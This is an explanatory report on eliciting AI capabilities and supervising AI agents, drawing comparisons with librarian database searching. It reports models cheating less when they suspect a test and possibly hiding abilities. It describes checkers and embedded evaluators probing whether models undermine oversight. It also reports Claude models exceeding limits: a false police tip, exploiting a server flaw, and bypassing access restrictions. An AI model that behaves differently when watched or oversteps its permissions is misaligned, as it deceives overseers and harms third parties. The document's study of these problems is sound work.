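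AISI's checklist covers this problem, which researchers call data leakage. It also asks staff to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and report methods that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that methods often don't transfer from one model or task to another. A working group looks after the more intuitive parts. Librarians spent more than forty years searching databases for clients before anyone wrote them a code of practice, whereas AISI's team standardised its elicitation experiments in about two months. The craft may not be finished, though, because AISI says that some of the checklist will keep changing.

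AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power. At the same prices, a developer that had spent $50 million on computing would have had to spend between $250 million and $1 billion to get an equal improvement from training alone. The range doesn't show how much any single method contributes.

METR has dealt with the problem partly by examining failures. METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether models could be dangerous when acting on their own, along with guidelines on elicitation. METR's accompanying guide covers elicitation gaps, meaning the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could have done. Some failures are spurious, such as when a download breaks halfway through a task. If a model solves 40 tasks out of 100, and testers put 20 of its 60 failures down to faults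 in the setup, its score becomes

40 / 80 = 50%

But if ten of those 20 were real failures, the score should be 40 / 90, or 44%. METR's guide warns that testers who wrongly treat failures as spurious will overestimate the model. Such judgements can change the result a good deal. METR said its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its own scoring decisions.

Testers also have to decide which users to imitate. AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and money for computing. A test that uses every method available estimates what a well-funded group could do, but gives little information about what a casual chatbot user could do.

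### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

In 2026 a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 clearly measured how much a harness can matter. The games, made by the nonprofit ARC Prize, are unfamiliar to the player and come without instructions, but people can solve all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from early that summer, scored 7.8% in the official test, The Decoder reports.

OpenAI put much of this down to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest part of the conversation when it grew too long, so the model kept forgetting what it had learned. OpenAI reran the games with the reasoning kept and old material summarised, and reported that these two settings tripled the score. ARC Prize replied that its standard setup left out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. A common setup is the right way to compare models under equal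 conditions, but it can't show the most that any one of them can do.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. ARC Prize describes the standard harness as a minimal interface that lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs of a stronger OpenAI model at different settings for how much it reasons:

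| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The score depended heavily on the reasoning setting with the standard harness, but with the adapted harness the model solved almost everything at every setting and at lower cost. At maximum effort, it also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

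The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The gap between the two scores shrank from 37 points to 30. Only the standard score had much room to rise, so a better model would narrow the gap even if the harness mattered as much as before on the hardest games.

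For a safety tester, the adapted score is the relevant one, because a determined user could get the same result. But very little of the improvement came from specialist knowledge of the puzzles. OpenAI says ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex already keep the reasoning and summarise old material, so an ordinary customer would have had better settings by default than the official test used. The patients and doctors, by contrast, got less from a model than it achieved in tests.

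A harness made for the puzzles may not be necessary either. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness for general use, reported that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.95% of ARC-AGI-3 with it, against an official score of 30.16%. The result comes from a vendor testing its own product, possibly on a different set of games. If it is right, a specialised harness could add almost nothing, and the important difference was between a very bare harness and a good general one. The same doesn't follow for work that needs facts from outside the model, where Salsabil and colleagues found that specialised systems kept their lead. techUK, summarising an AISI report on trends in advanced AI, also notes that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing the frontier.

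### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

Mathematics is a case where an advanced model needed little drawing out. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That is a result on

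372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

of them. Professional mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, and no prompt engineer coaxed the model through each one. Against this, the harness, the training and the choice of problems were all the work of specialists at OpenAI, who had done most of their part before anyone typed a prompt.

The other 3,600 or so problems are harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to solve them or may have needed a second attempt, a hint or a different starting point. A mathematician who is happy with 372 results can ignore the question, but a tester who wanted to say what the model couldn't do would have to spend time on elicitation for the failed problems. Elicitation mattered to different degrees in the two cases. A bare harness lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on the games by more than a third of the available points, while a single prompt was enough for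 hundreds of results in mathematics. A good harness with a simple request may draw out most of what a model can do, and finding the rest may take more work on the failed problems.

### When the model suspects a test

The methods described so far assume that the model is trying to do well. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on an ability that would lead to restrictions. In either case, the test would not measure what the model does in ordinary use, and giving the model better tools would not necessarily help.

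AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, drew on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

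Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring whether a model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested. The company searched the model's internal activity for signs that this belief had affected a choice, and found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little on how the choices changed. The audit is still a fair guide to the model's behaviour if the model only explained itself more carefully, but it is too favourable if the model avoided something it would otherwise have done.

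A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that the effect can be large. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. An obvious test might therefore reveal about a fifth of the cheating that a less obvious one would.

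peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, used one task and tried only one change to the prompt, picked from those in an earlier set of experiments. It also measured willingness to cheat, and a model can change its behaviour without hiding an ability. Still, a tester now has to make an exercise convincing as well as difficult, and to find out whether the model believed it. Database searchers had nothing like this to worry about, since Dialog returned the same records whoever was watching.

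### A legal reason to elicit well

Developers have commercial reasons to show what their models can do, but less reason to look hard for abilities that would delay a release. The European Union has tried to give them more reason to look. The safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the testing of advanced models.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires companies that sign the code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. They must also match what potential misusers could do and the way the developer expects people to use the model. The examples include prompt engineering, tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning and more computing time for each answer.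 The institute compares what eight developers report about their own methods. Some of the reported results allow five attempts at a question, and a model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would pass at least once on

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

of such questions, if the attempts were independent.

The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company can show in other ways that it complies with the underlying law, the EU's AI Act. But the Act is binding on providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

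The duty resembles the rules that preserved expert searching in systematic reviews, except that "state of the art" sets a standard that rises as the best testers improve. Despite those rules, many reviewers searched without a librarian, so the duty may not create much work for specialists either.

### Outside evaluators in the building

Until recently, outside testers usually got a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. It adds that evaluators need to see the company's procedures as well as the model, and that models' awareness of tests makes the pre-release check less reliable.

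Anthropic was the first to act on this in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models go wrong and to hold no shares in the company they examine. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access.

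OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Organisation | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
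| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest run of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |

Elicitation is an explicit part of two of these jobs. OpenAI's terms allow METR to run and refine its own "elicitation experiments", and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers whether tests can bring out attempts at subversion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a check on somebody else's tests, which is more like a librarian reviewing a search than running one.

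Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but makes the same complaint, and thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Apollo can publish what employees say in discussions only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

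Anthropic's arrangement has already produced a report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and much of METR's value lies in its reputation for good judgement.

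Apollo's team at OpenAI and METR's team at Anthropic total twelve people, working on models that serve hundreds of millions of people. Even if every large developer took in several such teams, the work would support a small profession at most.

### How much of the eliciting models do themselves

Models already do some of the specialists' work. Prompt optimisation software can test thousands of wordings on a scored set of tasks, and a model can build some of its own harness. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox for running code, it wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. Researchers had designed that kind of support by hand in the systems that Salsabil and colleagues examined.

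Anthropic also largely automated its audit for test awareness. Each transcript went to an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored the result from 1 to 10. No team of people could read that many transcripts as carefully, so automation allows some testing that would otherwise not happen.

Automation is easiest where success is obvious. A program can check whether a model has finished a maze or opened a locked file, so it can keep trying new methods until one works. It is harder to automate deciding that a failure was spurious, or that a test should imitate a well-funded group instead of a lone amateur, because no score settles either question. Astra's tools also came from a model trying its hardest to win. A model that was hiding an ability would be a poor choice to search for it, and a tester using a closely related model would need some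 independent reason to trust the search. The password experiments offer one, since a tester can hide an ability on purpose and see whether the automated searcher finds it.

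## 2025 to 2026: the human skill needed to supervise AI agents

Testers try to get as much as they can out of a model. People who give an agent a real job also have to judge what it produces, which is a separate skill. With a good prompt, a beginner can get a polished legal brief out of a model without knowing whether the cases it cites support the argument, while a retired judge who has never written a prompt could tell.

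*From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 workshop where software researchers and practitioners discussed the skill needed to supervise AI agents. They thought skill at prompting might not be enough for someone who didn't know the field, the project's constraints or how the organisation worked. Only six people took part in the discussion, so this is informed opinion rather than a finding.

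### Five jobs for one supervisor

Suppose a manager supervises the hotel's refund agent, which works through complaints overnight. The manager has to set the agent's goal, limit what it may do, notice if it goes wrong, check its results and stop it if necessary.

| Job | Knowledge of the hotel | Knowledge of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Which guests deserve a refund, and when goodwill matters more than the policy | What the agent assumes when the instructions don't cover a case |
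| Limit permissions | How large a mistake the hotel can afford | Where to set a ceiling, and whether the agent can get round it |
| Notice a wrong turn | That the policy it is quoting ended in March | Where the log is and which entries matter |
| Check the result | Whether the guest was owed the money | Which mistakes this model tends to make |
| Stop the run | Whether half-finished refunds do more harm than finished ones | How to stop it, and what keeps running afterwards |

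Checking the result depends mostly on knowing the hotel's business. Limiting permissions and stopping a run depend more on knowing the software, and a good product can make both easy with a sensible payment limit and an obvious stop button. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's freedom to act as a choice for its developers, however capable the agent is. Setting the goal and noticing when the agent goes wrong need both kinds of knowledge. The manager's knowledge of refunds will still apply when the next model arrives, though their knowledge of the agent may be out of date.

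### Bainbridge's ironies

Human supervision of machines caused problems long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to a human operator, who had to watch the machinery and take over if it failed.

Operators need practice to take over, and automation had removed it. Experienced operators move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments. Beginners overshoot in one direction and then the other. After a long spell of only watching, a once experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had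 learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

Watching was difficult too, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice if an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called such work "very boring but very responsible". At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

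Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or time on a simulator, and designing automatic systems to fail obviously. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Supervising an AI agent is easier than supervising an autopilot in one respect, because a manager can usually spend an hour on a draft contract, whereas a pilot may have seconds to respond. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be "impressive problem solvers". Her points that skills fade when a machine does the work, and that people are bad at watching machines, apply most directly to agents.

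### Doctors and colonoscopies

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some equipment now uses AI to mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

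The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. At the earlier rate they would have found adenomas in

0.284 × 648 = 184

patients in the second period, 39 more than they did. Neither the doctors nor the patients would have noticed, just as searchers didn't know which records they had missed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review that summarises these figures, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way. The original study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the time of year might explain the fall.

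*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It gives the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
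|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once they stop using AI. If so, people who supervise agents would benefit little, because their situation is more like that of the Polish doctors. They rely on AI most days and work without it only occasionally.

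Training with AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Anyone who supervises a programming agent must be able to find mistakes in its code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn to do this while AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

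The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The gap in marks was 4.15 out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not the 17 those averages imply. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is the kind of practice Bainbridge said automation removes.

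How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
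| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Those who handed over everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked about concepts, and scored 26 points lower on the quiz. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these groups, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. The groups are also very small, and the quiz, taken straight after the tasks, doesn't measure what anyone would know a year later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which can do the work without the user thinking out a series of questions.

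Other controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves people's immediate performance while leaving their unaided ability unchanged or worse, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). None of this proves that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. The data AI companies collect mostly show how people use skills they already have, so a shortage of competent supervisors could develop for years without appearing in the data.

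### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default for the user's permission before each command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

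Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in if something looks wrong. Users most often interrupted, in 32% of cases, to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked, so they were contributing knowledge of their own projects. In another 17% of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

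The figures don't show that experienced users interrupted at the right moments. An agent that never stops to ask also gives its user more to interrupt, and people who were unhappy with it probably left before their 750th session. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so there is often little to watch. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn. Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display for only half an hour, though an agent's log is rarely quiet.

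Asking users to approve every step turned out to be a poor safeguard, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate is partly justified, and users may reject a plan in order to refine it. But a plan briefly describes what the agent intends to do, so someone who knows the project can judge it, while a single command may mean little out of context.

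To find out how many dangerous commands people would catch, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command that would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but they were professionals who knew that someone was evaluating them.

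### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them, though it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, where it had been labelled as spam and had never reached a detective.

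Anyone who had looked at the page would have known, without any expertise, not to send the form, but 81 days passed before the police heard about the mistake. The failure began with the first two of the supervisor's jobs, because the goal was open-ended and the model had permission to submit forms to strangers' websites. The only protection left was somebody noticing, and nobody did in time.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said the cases it found did little real harm, and that in most of them the model had worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports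 that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This response tightens permissions, so it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

People could not have read everything anyway. In an earlier investigation, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in two stages to find models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At one minute each, reading them would take one person about 8 million hours, or 4,000 years of full-time work. Anthropic has also built a program that watches for models trying to break out of a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Bainbridge recommended this kind of automatic alarm, but people must still notice when it fails.

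### Letting a machine do the checking

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic checker the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. A second model examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic also tried the checker on the dangerous commands that it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The published totals give this breakdown:

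| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The checker alone stopped 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. Requiring the human tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more, raising the share to 89.6%. About one dangerous command in ten would have got past both.

Anthropic sells the checker, and its other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't clearly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and a model did the grading. When Apollo Research attacked the checker with made-up cases, improvements cut the share it missed from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions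 succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison would like to believe this result but calls such statements "big claims".

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Users who no longer see routine requests will have less practice when an important one arrives, which could make Bainbridge's problem worse. Seeing fewer requests could also help, since users reject plans far more often than commands and may read a request more carefully if they see two a week instead of a hundred a day.

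Formal proof, where it is possible, removes more of the human's work. Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the steps to know they are right. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came with code that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, the sort of mistake Lean would reject in a proof.

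The same method works on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying seL4, a single operating system kernel, had taken 20 person-years.

A supervisor still has to judge whether the statement that was proved is the right one. Suppose the hotel's programmers prove that their refund software never pays a guest more than the guest spent. Software that never pays any refunds would also satisfy that statement. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, but it covers only single-threaded programs and inputs up to a set size. An engineer has to know whether those limits matter in the product. The supervisor has one statement to judge instead of thousands of lines of code,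 but judging it takes knowledge of the subject. And much of what agents do, such as deciding whether an angry guest deserves a gesture of goodwill, has no exact statement to prove.

### Authors on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to test whether people understand their own papers, even though machines can check much of the field's output. Its 2027 programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the experimental rules, every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and name their authors. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

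Despite the rules, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the total for each of the previous two years. The video is meant to show that a person can explain why the result is true and what it is good for, which a correct proof doesn't show. But an author could read out a script that a model had written, and viewers can't ask a recording follow-up questions.

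In-person tests are harder to fake. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site that doesn't enforce any ban on AI, and matched them with the entrants to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds let in people who use AI to support their practice and keep out those who use it instead of practising. Both groups can produce equally good work with AI, so an employer looking for someone to supervise an agent would learn little from a portfolio.

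## 2023 to 2026: the comparison is drawn and disputed

Librarians noticed the resemblance between prompting and database searching within months of ChatGPT's release. In the 2023 blog post *Prompt engineering*, Tay asked whether librarians were "the next prompt engineers". Librarians already knew how to find out what a client wanted and put it into a form a machine could use. Some people have since used the comparison to argue that the searchers' skill has found a new use, and others to argue that prompt engineers will disappear as the searchers did.

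### The case for an old skill in a new place

Mary Ellen Bates does research for business clients and learned to search when Dialog ran week-long training courses. Bates (2024), in *Librarians as Prompt Engineers*, describes trying clients' questions on chatbots. One client had asked for cost-effective ways to market a small business, and Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all listed standard advice such as blogging and social media. When Bates asked for the best strategies instead, many of the suggestions were still cheap, but the chatbots also advised working out who the ideal customer was. Another client wanted to measure the success of a diversity programme. When the question used the word "measure", the answers covered statistics and compliance, but when it used "evaluate", they advised starting from the organisation's goals.

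Each client's question contained an assumption, and the chatbots did not challenge it. Bates argues that a good librarian would have noticed it in the reference interview. This version of the comparison is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on Dialog's commands. But Bates tested only two questions, on chatbots from early 2024, and was the only judge of the answers.

HxLibraries' *I'll never look at a prompt the same way again*, by a librarian who trained on Dialog, calls prompting "the latest in a lineage of querying techniques". The librarian and a marketing professor asked 47 students to research a local market for electric cars with Microsoft's Copilot, taught them to specify details such as purpose and tone, and had them repeat the task. Students handed in 45 sets of prompts and answers before the lesson and 28 after it. The ratings of the prompts were not ready when the librarian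 wrote, and students may do better on a second attempt even without a lesson.

Marchionini places prompting in a line of research on search strategy that goes back to the 1970s. A recent example is Chirag Shah's method, in which several people judge a prompt's results separately, compare their judgements, agree on criteria and then revise the prompt. It takes at least four times the resources of one person or model working alone.

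Marchionini's history is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to make a living from prompting. Most information schools required a course in online searching during the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers then worked on making search accessible to everyone, and the field survived partly because this work made its first practitioners less necessary. Frederick (2024), in *Prompt engineering*, thinks many librarians have the abilities a prompt engineer needs, but concedes that they are generally not considered prime candidates for the jobs.

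### The case for a break

In 2026 Tay argued that the comparison with Dialog "flatters the commodity", his term for the increasingly common ability to get useful work out of a chatbot. Dialog's commands had exact meanings, so a searcher who knew them could predict what the computer would do. A prompt only makes some replies more likely than others, and knowing database syntax gives no special insight into how it does so. Searchers also learned to break down a problem and revise their first attempt, but lawyers and engineers do this too.

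Search habits can even make prompting harder. When Tay first wrote long prompts in 2023, they felt wrong because years of searching had taught him to reduce a question to its key words. He expected prompting to become like using email, which everyone can do with varying skill, and thought a librarian could teach the main points in an hour.

Tay thinks two other kinds of knowledge remain scarce. One is knowledge of the subject. A review librarian can tell when a search strategy is poor, but would have little advantage in designing a system for legal reasoning, where a lawyer knows which mistakes matter. The other is the ability to build a dependable system around a model. In the 1980s and 1990s, librarians tried to put reference expertise into programs such as PLEXUS and Answerman, and builders of expert systems found it hard to turn experts' unspoken judgement into explicit rules. Language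 models make it easier to write such knowledge down, but somebody still has to decide what good practice is.

The argument about subject knowledge is the stronger of the two. Tay's own trials suggested that recent models with ordinary web search came close to his elaborate PubMed agent, so system building may become common too.

The two sides also disagree about whether the job will last. USC's *Taming the Genie* (2025) predicts that prompt engineers will be as temporary as the researchers who mastered Boolean operators on early search engines. The programmer Willison (2023), in *In defense of prompt engineering*, expected the work to keep getting deeper and more sophisticated for many years, partly because a new model could break prompts written for the old one. Anthropic's advertisement for someone to adjust Claude Code's instructions to each new model supports Willison's view, but the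 small number of such jobs supports USC's.

Much of the disagreement arises because Bates is considering the interview part of the searcher's work, while Tay is considering the commands. An experiment could compare how trained interviewers and ordinary users do with the same up-to-date chatbot and a set of badly framed questions. Until someone runs one, Bates's case rests on examples and Tay's on the experience of building one system.

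### When people stop asking an expert

In a theory of when people pay for someone else's knowledge, published by Luis Garicano in 2000, people solve the problems they can and take harder ones to someone who knows more and whose time is expensive. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) shows that a later version can describe a market for consultants or referrals as well as a firm, so it can be applied to a chemist who consults a librarian.

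A stripped-down version shows how it works. Suppose a client who has learned an amount z still can't answer a share e^(−z) of their questions. Learning costs c for each unit of z, spread over the client's questions, and asking an expert costs h per question, including the fee, the wait and the trouble of explaining. The average cost of a question is

cz + h × e^(−z)

which is lowest when

e^(−z) = c / h

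The client therefore passes on a share c / h of the questions. If learning costs as much as asking, or more, the client learns nothing and passes on everything. With invented costs, the history of searching looks like this:

| Period | Cost of learning (c) | Cost of asking (h) | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialog in 1975 | $60 | $50 | All |
| CD-ROM in 1988 | $20 | $50 | 40% |
| Free MEDLINE in 2000 | $2 | $50 | 4% |

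As learning gets easier, experts receive fewer questions, and only the hard ones. This is roughly what happened to search intermediaries, whose remaining work included systematic reviews and patent searches.

The theory is less successful at explaining how little remained. If people had passed on just 3% of the 21 million MEDLINE searches of April 2000, librarians would have received

3% × 21 million = 630,000

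which is more than the library's system handled in an average month of 1996. The comparison is rough because one question may take several searches, but mediated searching fell when it might have held steady. In Garicano's theory, people know when they have failed to solve a problem. Someone with eleven good articles on the screen had no reason to think that the search had failed.

Chatbots also make learning cheap, so the theory predicts that AI operators will get few ordinary requests and some very hard ones. That fits the jobs at Anthropic and in safety testing. But people who need help no longer have to ask a human. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to Garicano's theory and find that its effects depend on how much it knows and whether it can work alone:

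- **AI that works alone and knows as much as an ordinary worker** takes over routine work. The most knowledgeable people supervise it and gain, while the least knowledgeable lose.
- **AI that works alone and knows as much as an expert** also answers the hard questions. Beginners ask it instead of a person, and the weakest experts go back to routine work. The best experts still gain, because AI does their routine work cheaply.
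- **AI that can only give advice** helps the least knowledgeable most, and competes with human advisers.

AI operators would do well in the first case. In the second, only a few very good ones would remain. OpenAI's results on open mathematics problems suggest that some fields have already reached the second case.

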